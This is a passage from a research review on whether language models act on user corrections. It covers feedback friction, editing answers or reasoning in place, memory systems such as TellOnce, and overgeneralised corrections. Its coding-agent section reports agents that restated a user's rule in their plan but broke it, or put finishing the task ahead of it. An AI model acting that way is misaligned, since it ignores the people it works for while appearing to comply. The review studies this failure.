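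The teachers were eight people from the researchers' institute. They took an average of 2.7 actions per question and spent an average of 19 minutes. By the end, TeachMe answered 97% of the taught questions correctly. That figure measures uptake, meaning whether the model acts on a correction in the problem where the user gave it. It is higher because the teachers could keep correcting the model until its answer was right.

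On the 26 test questions, average accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 test answers across the eight users, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In about half of the improvements the researchers analysed, which were a subset of the 41, TeachMe used a relevant fact from memory in a good proof. In about 20%, a slightly relevant fact led to a good proof, and in about 10%, the retrieved sentences prompted the model to generate a relevant premise of its own. The remaining 20% or so had bad proofs that happened to score highest. In 4 of the 7 losses, the search found a relevant fact, but the model did not use it or built a bad proof on it.

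This gain of 17 points is almost four times the gain in the simulated experiment, but the two aren't comparable because the researchers chose questions on which TeachMe did badly. It started with many wrong answers and few right ones, so even random changes could raise its score.

The search was also much easier in the user study. Users averaged 2.7 actions per question, or about 13 or 14 over the five questions. Even counting the premises that TeachMe stores when a user approves a proof, each memory probably held a few dozen sentences at most, and nearly all of them would have concerned the five topics in the test. In the simulated OBQA experiment, the memory probably held several hundred facts. The user study therefore hardly tested the search, which caused most of the failures in the larger experiment.

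The 208 answers are also weaker evidence than 208 independent answers would be, because they come from 26 questions, repeated for eight users, and those questions depend on only five facts. If one of the five was especially easy to teach, it would raise every user's score. The study does show that people who read the proofs could write statements that helped with questions they hadn't seen. The simulated experiment could not have shown this because its facts came ready-made.

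### What kind of carry-over this was

Both experiments tested whether storing a true general statement after TeachMe failed one question helped it answer another that depended on the same statement. In the user study, every test question shared its core fact with a taught question. In the simulated experiment, test questions often shared a core fact with taught ones because the questions were split at random between teaching and testing.

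Dalvi Mishra and colleagues created this overlap deliberately. The original QuaRTz split kept all questions about the same statement together, so that a system would face unfamiliar topics in the test. The researchers redivided the original training questions at random, because they thought a meaningful test of feedback needs some overlap in topic. This is reasonable, since we shouldn't expect teaching a system about copper to improve its answers about owls. But it means that a "new question" here is usually a new application of a fact that already had a question in the teaching set.

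Some of the test questions may have been barely new. If the researchers split the QuaRTz questions individually, about half of the test questions would have had their near-twin in the teaching set. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) offer the new split only on request in *Supplementary data for "Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems"*, so that page doesn't show whether they kept twins together. Twins matter less for TeachMe than for a model that trains on the questions, because TeachMe stores only the core fact in memory. But they do make the memory more likely to contain exactly the fact a test question needs.

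The wording of the facts also favored the system. The simulated teacher stored the same sentences that crowdworkers had used to write the questions. For OBQA, those sentences came from WorldTree, a collection of science facts that also supplied the premises for the model's training proofs. The model may have handled these sentences better than a user's own phrasing.

Neither experiment properly tested the correction of a false belief, because the simulated teacher only added true facts and never denied a false statement. In the toad question, TeachMe's proof relied on the premise "Animals are warm blooded." A user would probably mark that premise as false, but the simulated teacher would have supplied "A mammal is warm-blooded", which doesn't contradict it. With both sentences in memory, TeachMe could still conclude that a snake is warm-blooded because a snake is an animal.

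The human teachers could deny premises, but only 12% of their actions marked a fact as false, while 61% supplied a new or missing one. The eight teachers each had five questions and averaged 2.7 actions per question, for a total of about 108 actions. Roughly 13 of these were denials and 66 were additions. The published test scores combine the effects of all the actions.

Users may have preferred additions because denying a premise removes a bad proof without supplying the premises for a good one. Many wrong answers also contain no false premise to deny. Tafjord and colleagues classified 51 OBQA questions that Entailer got wrong when it used a proof but right when it answered directly. They attributed 33% of these errors to a false belief, 47% to faulty reasoning, and 20% to problems with the questions.

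A proper test of denial would need groups of questions that a model gets wrong because of the same false belief. For the belief that copper is magnetic, the group might include questions about pennies, pans and wire. A person would deny the belief once, and the researchers would check the answers to the other questions. OBQA and QuaRTz don't directly provide such groups, because they group questions by the true fact behind the right answer. Two wrong answers in the same group may come from different false beliefs.

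## Do current models act on a correction to the problem at hand?

TeachMe's control program could make the model start a proof with the user's sentence. Most people who correct a language model today have no such program and instead type a reply, which joins the model's context (all the text the model works from). The model then tries again.

Early results suggested that finding the mistake was the hard part. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) reported that models of that time often failed to identify the faulty step in a piece of reasoning. When given its location, the models could often repair the reasoning by writing a new step and continuing from there. Later experiments gave models much more help than a location, but the models still failed to use some of it.

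### Ten rounds of good feedback

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models nearly the best feedback possible. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model writes feedback and the solver tries again, for up to ten rounds. The second model sees the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. It may explain which step is wrong but may not reveal the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears in the feedback.

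The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The researchers compared three grades of feedback: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an analysis the solver wrote after seeing the right answer, and an analysis by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Better feedback raised scores. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick scored about 47% with the bare statement and 73% with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis.

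But every solver levelled off, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Jiang and colleagues compare the final accuracies with the accuracy an ideal solver would reach if it used all the feedback it received. This ceiling is lower where the feedback was flawed. Even the best solvers finished 15–25% below it on AIME (around five to seven problems) and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

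GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it understood none of the feedback. Yet after ten rounds with the bare statement, Maverick had answered only about 86% correctly. The researchers noticed that on multiple-choice questions solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options. They tried drawing 25 answers in each round and discarding any that the solver had already given. This raised accuracy on every type of task they tried it on, though not to the ceiling, so repetition explains part of what they call feedback friction.

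They also had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, sort the questions that the Claude models never solved by why they failed. Depending on the dataset, it attributed 63–100% of them to a failure to follow good feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. But "failure to follow good feedback" covers both solvers that ignore a correction and solvers that try to apply it but lack the skill. No solver got above 20% at multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16, which looks more like a lack of skill.

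On questions of plain fact, the feedback model could not give the correction because it was not allowed to reveal the answer. In the paper's example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback model criticized its focus on wheat and advised it to review the historical timeline, but Scout answered "wheat" again. A TeachMe user could have named the right crop. The shortfalls on AIME and GPQA are better evidence of whether models act on corrections, because the feedback model had worked solutions to those problems and could point to a particular step.

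Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this friction and didn't find one. Neither a solver's confidence in its first answer nor the popularity of the people and things in a question, measured by Wikipedia page views, predicted whether the solver would improve. Harder problems did not always produce more friction, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The questions themselves didn't explain it either. Of the questions that at least one Llama model failed to solve, all three failed only 7% on GPQA and 36% (5 of 14) on AIME.

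These checks rule out a simple, strong link to any of those factors, mostly in Llama models. They don't test whether the failed attempts in the solver's prompt are a cause, because the prompt always included all of them.

### A newer model and planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on an easier task. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions from real users, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant four types of small error, such as naming the wrong software library or reversing a condition, in separate copies of each answer, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each flawed answer once, with or without a short comment from a simulated user.

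| Share of planted errors fixed | No comment | "That's wrong" | Says what is wrong | Says how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The two middle columns come from a smaller sample of 400 answers. Elsewhere, the paper gives Qwen's figures as 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with the fullest comment, but the pattern is the same.

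Gemini 3 Flash found most of the errors by itself. Of those it missed, it fixed roughly three-quarters when a comment of a sentence or two gave the solution. That is a good rate, but the model still failed to act on about a quarter of the corrections it needed. These errors may also have been easier to correct than a model's own misconceptions, such as a belief that copper is magnetic, because Gemini had planted them on purpose in another model's answers.

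The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 comments that real users had made to chatbots. Comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. An automated judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the comment. These figures are less certain than those for the planted errors because the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 on the planted errors.

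Automated judges can also fail to prefer a corrected answer. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when it had the comment. The researchers showed both revisions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which was better without mentioning the error. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time for the real conversations. The same judge had preferred o3's original answers to the flawed copies at least 96% of the time, when the planted error was the only difference. Revisions made without a comment contained more changes of style, and the researchers think these swayed the judge. A study that measures uptake by asking a model which answer is better could therefore miss many successful corrections.

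### Editing the answer instead of replying to it

Suppose a model has written that a penny is made of copper, that magnets attract copper, and that a magnet will therefore attract a penny. In an ordinary chat, the user replies that magnets don't attract copper, and the model writes a new answer with the old one still in its context. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user instead correct the claim about magnets in the model's answer and delete the conclusion that depends on it. The model then continues from the edited text as if it had written all of it.

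To test this at scale, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in place of the user. It had access to the right answer when writing feedback but was not supposed to reveal it. For in-place feedback, a second GPT-5-mini agent turned that feedback into an edit. The researchers also combined the two methods by sending the model the edited answer as a new message and keeping the whole earlier conversation in its context. The table shows the share of questions that two small models had answered correctly by the last of ten turns.

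| Questions and model | First answer | Replies | Edited answer sent as a reply | Editing in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.0% |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |

The GPQA subset used here has 126 questions without answer options, so a model could not succeed by elimination. MATH-hard has 500 difficult competition problems.

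To see what the edits changed, Choi and colleagues used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. Each cell of the solution grid has one correct value, so a program can identify every error. After each attempt it flagged up to four wrong cells with corrections such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers then compared each attempt with the next one, using three ratios:

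- Correct content kept = cells right in both attempts ÷ cells right in the earlier attempt
- Flagged errors fixed = flagged cells that are right in the later attempt ÷ all flagged cells
- Unflagged errors fixed = unflagged wrong cells that are right in the later attempt ÷ all unflagged wrong cells

Suppose an attempt gets 10 of 20 cells right and the program flags 4 of the 10 errors. If the next attempt keeps 9 of the right cells and fixes 3 of the flagged errors and 1 of the other 6, the ratios are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.17. The share of flagged errors fixed measures uptake in the narrowest sense. The share of unflagged errors fixed shows whether the model worked out what else had to change. Getting the model to do this is much of the reason for correcting a premise instead of an answer.

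With ordinary replies, the small models kept over 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they fixed a shrinking share of both flagged and unflagged errors as the conversation went on, and the share for unflagged errors eventually fell below 10%. Some decline is expected, since models tend to fix the easy errors first. Editing in place did better on unflagged errors at every turn and on flagged errors in the later turns. By then it had already removed more errors, so the remaining ones were probably harder.

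Claude 4.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, rated only 40.6% of the automated editor's edits on MATH-hard and 53.9% on ZebraLogic as appropriate. On MATH-hard, a third of the edits addressed only part of the feedback, and another 18% deleted sound reasoning. Choi and colleagues expect a bigger advantage with human editors, who should make cleaner edits. That seems plausible when the person knows how to fix the passage.

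Some of the gain from editing may also be the work of GPT-5-mini, which is much stronger than the models it corrected. An edit puts GPT-5-mini's sentences directly into the answer, whereas with a reply the weaker model has to make the repair itself. The editor's published instructions also include a slot for an answer, apparently the correct one.

Fifteen people who had each written at least one research paper in English tried the method. They corrected summaries that Gemma 3 27B had written of papers they knew well. On average they rated editing above replying on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. They gave the highest ratings to a mode that let them do both, and many restructured the text by replying and then edited the details. They complained that when they replied, the model repeated mistakes they had corrected and undid changes they had accepted,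 which fits the puzzle results. Some said that editing was little use when they didn't know how to fix a passage themselves. The study recorded only people's ratings, so we don't know which method produced more accurate summaries.

### Editing a chain of thought

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) lets the user edit a model's chain of thought, the free-form reasoning it writes before its answer, like a document with tracked changes. A program then trims filler phrases from the text before the edit and masks the numbers there, so that they don't prompt the model to reproduce its old solution. It puts asterisks around the edited passage for emphasis and deletes everything after it except section headings. Another model condenses the result into a short outline, which the program submits with the original question in a new session.

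The researchers report a correction rate, the share of corrections after which the model got the targeted step right. This rate measures almost directly how often the model acts on a correction.

| Model | Replies | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |

Editing added 11 to 13 points for these models. The abstract's figure of over 25% is a relative improvement, averaged over the main experiments.

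In most of the experiments, a model with access to a reference solution played the part of the user. On 200 problems that the solver had first failed, this automated corrector led it to the right answer in 150 cases within four rounds, compared with 172 for human correctors. That is fairly close, but one of the paper's examples shows how an automated corrector can go wrong. The solver misread which line was steeper on a graph of voltage against current for two batteries. The corrector rightly told it to check, but the solver repeated the misreading. The corrector then told it that a steeper line means a smaller internal resistance, which is false. The solver accepted this and reached the official answer because the two errors cancelled out.

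The condensing model can also introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues checked 617 of its outlines and found that 87% preserved the user's edit. The solver got the step right 89% of the time when the outline preserved the edit and 70% of the time when the outline misstated it. Many successes may therefore come more from a fresh attempt with a tidier prompt than from the exact content of the correction.

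### Does the old text pull the model back?

Both groups that tested editing suggest that a faulty argument in the context makes a model more likely to produce a similar one, much as a forced first premise shapes the rest of a proof in TeachMe. Choi and colleagues conjecture that the model copies patterns from earlier in the conversation, which would preserve correct content but also repeat errors. This would explain why the solvers in the feedback friction study kept giving answers they had been told were wrong. The ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, support only part of this account.

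Sending the small models the edited answer as a reply left all the old mistakes in the context. On GPQA, Qwen still got about two-thirds of the advantage that editing in place had over ordinary replies, and Gemma got more than nine-tenths. Most of the benefit on GPQA therefore came from having the correction already written into the reasoning. On MATH-hard, Qwen got none of the advantage and Gemma got a little over a third. The remaining advantage can't be credited to deleting the old text alone, because editing in place also has the model continue its own answer instead of responding to a message.

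Another baseline kept only the latest answer and the three most recent pieces of feedback. It did worse than the full conversation on both GPQA and MATH-hard for all three small models, including a drop from 86.2% to 77.4% for Qwen on MATH-hard. This suggests that a build-up of old answers is not the main problem, since removing them should then have helped. However, the latest faulty answer was still in the context, so the result is compatible with the narrower claim that this answer causes most of the harm.

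On ZebraLogic, the researchers regenerated each attempt with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. Removing the older history made the models worse at keeping correct cells, but it made Gemma and Llama better at fixing unflagged errors. On flagged errors, Qwen did better with the history, while Llama did better with it at first and worse later. The older history seems to interfere more with working out the consequences of a correction than with accepting the correction.

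The closest to a clean test used feedback that identified what was wrong but not how to fix it, so the editor had much less to add. Editing in place still scored higher, by 23.0% to 15.9% for Qwen on GPQA, 15.1% to 11.1% for Gemma on GPQA, and 72.2% to 67.0% for Gemma on MATH-hard. This supports the idea that removing faulty text helps, although the GPQA differences are only nine questions for Qwen and five for Gemma.

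The same test provides some evidence that replacing a false premise works better than only denying it. When the feedback included the fix, Qwen reached 69.0% on GPQA with edits and 46.0% with replies. Without the fix, it reached only 23.0% and 15.9%. TeachMe's users supplied facts far more often than they denied them, which was probably the better strategy for models like these.

The ablation in *Deep Interaction* doesn't isolate the effect of conversation history or of leftover faulty reasoning, because each variant changed more than one thing. Giving the solver three rounds of conversation history lowered the correction rate by about 11%, but that variant also removed the user's edit. Leaving out the text processing, which deletes the old reasoning after the edit, lowered the rate by about 23%. That fits the idea that leftover faulty text does harm, but the same change also removed the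 masking, trimming and emphasis.

It is unclear how much of this applies to stronger models. The table below, calculated from Choi and colleagues' results, gives the advantage of editing in place over replying, after four rounds of feedback.

| Model | GPQA | MATH-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 points | 7.0 points |
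| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |

The researchers suggest that the larger models had less room to improve and followed instructions better. Lack of room can't explain the GPQA figures, since both larger models still got nearly half the questions wrong with replies. Better instruction-following is the more likely explanation. If it is right, the advantage might shrink further in the best models of late 2026, which are all stronger than any model in these experiments. But Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their own method. Editing raised the correction rate by 1.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 7.6 points for one with 32 billion and 5.7 points for one with 72 billion.

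Editing in place also needs a service that lets a model continue from altered text, which most commercial providers did not offer when Choi and colleagues wrote. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by sending the edited reasoning as a new prompt, but the user still has to be able to see it.

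## Do stored corrections change what current systems do later?

A user's reply or edit affects only the current conversation. For a correction to affect later work, a program has to save it and retrieve it at the right time. Many current AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out long tasks) have a memory for this purpose. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents with access to past corrections stop doing what the user corrected.

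### Rules that agents can see and still break

The researchers reviewed two months of one user's conversations with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. In one (paraphrased) example, the user complains that the agent has left debug files behind again and tells it to clean them up before stopping. The researchers turned 19 of these cases into test tasks, removing the user's preference from each task description. They used 29 checks, such as whether any temporary files remained at the end, to see which preferences the agents followed. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

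| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0, a memory system for agents | 42.5% |
| The written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and a check on the agent's work | 70.1% |

In TeachMe's main experiment, failed searches caused more than half of the remaining errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, agents broke 45% of the preferences even when they could see every rule, and picking out the relevant rules for them made no difference. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't carry it out, or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

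Some of the gap between Mem0's 42.5% and the 55.0% may come from better-written rules, because Mem0 built its memories from past corrections automatically, while the researchers wrote the 29 rules by hand to represent the preferences in the test. The last setup both added conditions to the rules and had a program check the work against them, so their separate effects are unknown. The percentages come from one user and 29 checks, so they are weak evidence of how often agents in general ignore corrections.

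### Learning from corrections, then freezing the memory

The researchers' system, TellOnce, writes such rules itself. A model decides whether each user message contains a lasting correction. "Be detailed this time" changes only the current reply, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. TellOnce saves each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It compares new rules with existing ones so that it can revise an old rule instead of adding a conflicting one.

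TellOnce then tries to turn the rule into a check. For example, if the user has asked the agent to preserve comments that explain workarounds in a particular project, the check compares the file before and after an edit. It passes if the reason for the workaround is still understandable, even in different words, and it doesn't apply to other projects. TellOnce first generates three to nine test cases for the check, and a separate model call labels them without access to the expected labels. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gives the right result on every case. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision, up to three times. If TellOnce can't produce a reliable check for a clear rule, it still shows the rule to the agent.

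To test whether corrections carried over, the researchers had three simulated users correct the agents on one set of tasks. They then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. ClawArena tests agents in environments where information changes, and the travel-planning tasks come from the MemoryArena benchmark. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

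| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
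| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

In travel planning, most of the improvement came from putting well-written rules in the context. On ClawArena, selecting the relevant rules and checking the work cut violations by another 17 to 20 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference on more than two-thirds of the questions. The corrections made the agents follow instructions more often, but their task scores hardly changed.

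In another experiment, using the SWE-Together coding benchmark, a simulated user tried to improve the agent's work by supplying missing information and pointing out problems in its solution. After learning from 60 tasks, the agents attempted 49 new ones. Before any feedback on the new task, memory raised the average quality score from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are small, but they measure what the agents carried over from earlier tasks better than the gains at the end of each conversation (0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol), because by then the user had also given feedback on the new task.

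### From corrections of behavior to corrections of fact

The corrections in TellOnce are mostly about behavior, and TellOnce instructs agents not to treat learned rules as factual evidence about a task. Its results therefore don't directly show whether a stored correction would stop an agent from using the false premise that copper is magnetic.

Stored facts may be easier for a model to apply than stored preferences in one way and harder in another. An agent can complete a coding task while ignoring a preference about debug files, but ignoring a relevant fact will often make its answer wrong. A model working toward a correct answer therefore has more reason to use the fact. However, a rule about debug files specifies exactly what to do, while a fact about copper is useful only in combination with other facts, such as what a pan is made of. It is also harder to check whether a model has used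 a fact, because an answer about a pan may rely on a false belief about copper without stating it, whereas a program can look for leftover files.

Two findings probably transfer to current systems. A model may not use a correction even when it is in the context, and a separate check on the result can catch some of these failures. TeachMe does a version of this check when it scores each premise of a new proof with the retrieved corrections in its context. An agent that writes ordinary prose would need another model to look for premises that contradict the stored corrections.

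### Who supplied the corrections, and what carried over

Four other studies from 2026 stored lessons from feedback without changing the model's weights, but none used human correctors. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), a language model judged writing against a rubric that the writer couldn't see. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) took its feedback from the automatic evaluator of a benchmark about serving bank customers. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes MERIT, which repairs database queries using an evaluator's verdict. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) used tests, proof checkers and similar programs to find out which changes to a failed action would have worked.

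| Study | Feedback | What the system stored | Later tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | A critique of each text | General notes on how to write | New texts under the same rubrics | Score of 0.78, against 0.52 without memory |
| Tablan and colleagues | A verdict and, after a failure, the verified solution | Rules of the form "when this happens, do that" | The same tasks again | 17.0% of attempts succeeded, against 6.4% |
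| Vo and colleagues | "Right" or "wrong" | The model's successful repairs and some failed ones | New questions, often about the same databases | 69.8% against 66.3%, and 48.4% against 47.4% |
| Pu and colleagues | Test results for alternative actions | The failed action, a better one and conditions for reuse | New tasks of the same types | Average gain of 12.6 points |

Tablan and colleagues' large gain came almost entirely from repeating tasks. Their agents attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. In the first round, the agent based on the model Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory and corrections and 9 with them. By the fourth round, it solved 23 with them. Late in the first round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but they made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that each task depends on its own decisive rule. They didn't test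 unseen types of task.

The corrections were unreliable even on repeated tasks. When Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time. The simulated customer's words varied between rounds, so the agent had to recognise the situation each time. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

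MERIT improved accuracy on new questions by 3.45 points on Spider, a standard set of database questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 5 points. On BIRD, which has larger and more specialised databases, the gain was 1.09 points and the interval extended down to zero. MERIT sorted its memories by type of error and by whether the repair had worked, but it did no better than a plain search over past repairs.

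Most of what carried over seems to have been knowledge of particular databases. When MERIT could use only memories from other databases, its accuracy on BIRD fell to 45.7%, below the 47.4% it reached with no memory. On Spider, its accuracy was 68.9%, still above the 66.3% it reached with no memory. A stored repair can record how the tables in one database are related, which the model needs to know for other questions about that database, but this information may mislead it on other databases.

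COUNTERMEM's results show a similar pattern. The system succeeded on 67.4% of new requests that concerned the same environment, such as the same database, and on 52.6% of those in a new environment. Its overall gain of 12.6 points is the strongest evidence here of carry-over to new tasks, but some of the comparison scores are odd. For one agent, generating several extra candidates for each coding task lowered the score from 48.7 to 38.1. Extra candidates shouldn't hurt that much unless the method of choosing among them was poor or the scores were very noisy.

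Gallego's scores of 0.78 and 0.52 rest on very few texts: they come from a run of 12 writing tasks and count only the final task in each of the five categories. Some rubrics rewarded unusual styles that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as describing colors as sounds, so one round of feedback could help a great deal with the next text in the same category. This carry-over is useful, but it involves a standard for writing rather than a fact.

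TeachMe's test questions also tended to share a fact with the questions used for teaching. In all these studies, stored corrections helped most when the later task was the same as the earlier one or shared something specific with it, such as a rubric or a database.

### Too narrow and too broad

Suppose a system says that a magnet attracts a penny because pennies are metal and magnets attract metal. The user replies, "Not all metals are magnetic," and the system stores the sentence. Later, someone asks whether a magnet attracts a gold ring and an iron nail.

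If the system answers that a magnet attracts the ring because gold is a metal, it has applied the correction too narrowly, perhaps because the search didn't find the stored sentence or the model took it to be only about pennies. If the system answers that a magnet doesn't attract the nail, it has applied the correction too broadly. The user's sentence rules out the inference from "metal" to "magnetic" but doesn't specify which metals are magnetic, so the model has to supply that information.

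A test with questions only about gold rings and copper pans would miss the second error, because a system that treated all metals as non-magnetic would answer every question correctly. The test also needs questions where the correction seems to change the answer but shouldn't.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, built such tests for instructions about behavior. One instruction was to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. A request to write a queue in Python was in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution was out of scope. The difficult questions were the "near-scope" ones, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but calls for an explanation. They found that putting the instruction in the prompt made models apply it where it didn't belong. With existing methods, the better a model followed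 an instruction in scope, the more its behavior changed out of scope.

Their remedy, called C3PO, trains the model on examples of where the instruction does and doesn't apply. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope questions, and the researchers add unrelated ones from an existing dataset. The model answers them all, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the instruction. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

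total loss = preference loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

The preference loss falls as the model comes to favor its revised answers over the originals. The imitation losses rise if the model departs from its original answers to the other questions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of these losses. C3PO followed instructions about as well as prompting did and reduced overgeneralization by 30%. Unlike a memory, however, it requires a round of training for each piece of feedback.

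Newer models still over-apply stored preferences. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave stored preferences out of messages to third parties when they would be inappropriate. For example, a user who likes jokes may not want one in a letter to a court. Models that followed preferences more reliably also over-applied them more, a pattern Stephan and colleagues had found two years earlier. Neither better reasoning ability nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem.

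Part of the difficulty may come when the model writes its answer. *PairPref* (2026) reports that models often selected the appropriate reply but applied the preference in both answers they generated. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has the model label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" separately from writing the response. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models give more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. This fits with over-application, though attention scores alone don't establish what caused an answer.

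A correction can also become too broad when a model writes the memory entry. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about a user and found that 35–49% of the personal claims they then made had no support in those facts. The five models that accumulated such inferences fastest removed only 0.4–5% of them. Similarly, a model that summarised "not all metals are magnetic" as "metals are not magnetic" would store an overgeneralization. Saving the user's exact words, as TeachMe does, avoids that error.

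COUNTERMEM stores each correction with explicit conditions for when it applies. Suppose an agent wrote "age > 18" in a query for people aged at least 18, and the system found that "age >= 18" works. The memory entry limits this correction to requests that include the boundary value, because the same change would be a mistake in a later request for people strictly above 18. On 60 pairs of such look-alike tasks, the researchers report a harmful-use rate of 11.8%, which rose to 34.2% when they removed the conditions from the memory entries. Even with the conditions in place, the system solved only about half of the look-alike tasks.

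A valid correction offered at the wrong moment could lose all its benefit. When Pu and colleagues reassigned stored corrections to the wrong decisions, gains of 18.5 and 8.2 points for two types of agent became losses of about one point. An entry about magnets would ideally also say that it applies when the system infers that something is magnetic merely because it is metal, but not to iron or steel. Few users would write all that, so the system would have to work out the conditions or ask.

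### Writing the correction into the weights

If changing a model's weights taught it that copper isn't magnetic, it could answer questions about pans without searching for a stored correction. But researchers who edit models have repeatedly found that a model can learn to state a new fact without using it.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes a person's citizenship, the model should also change its answer about who leads that person's country. Prominent editing methods often failed to make these changes. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested questions that combine an edited fact with others. On a set of real-world changes, most methods taught the model the edited facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on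 the combined questions was far lower than before editing. Accuracy fell further when researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once.

Chain of thought improved the results substantially. A model that first writes out the edited fact can then use it as ordinary text in the next step. Any system that states its premises before it answers has this advantage.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) still found a gap between stating a fact and using it. After fine-tuning (ordinary further training) on new facts, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97–100% of them. Without chain of thought, however, they correctly answered only about 30% of 213 questions that required a further step from the new fact. With their original facts, they had correctly answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions.

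Shi traced the failure to the models' middle layers. To name the leader of the country a person is a citizen of, a model must first represent the country and then look up its leader, and the lookup starts using that representation in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had changed the models' output but left the middle layers representing something closer to the old country. When Shi replaced that internal state with the one the original model formed on reading the new country's name, one model's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

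Shi's proposed method, LEGIBLE, therefore trains the internal state as well as the words. To the usual training loss it adds this term:

L(read) = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

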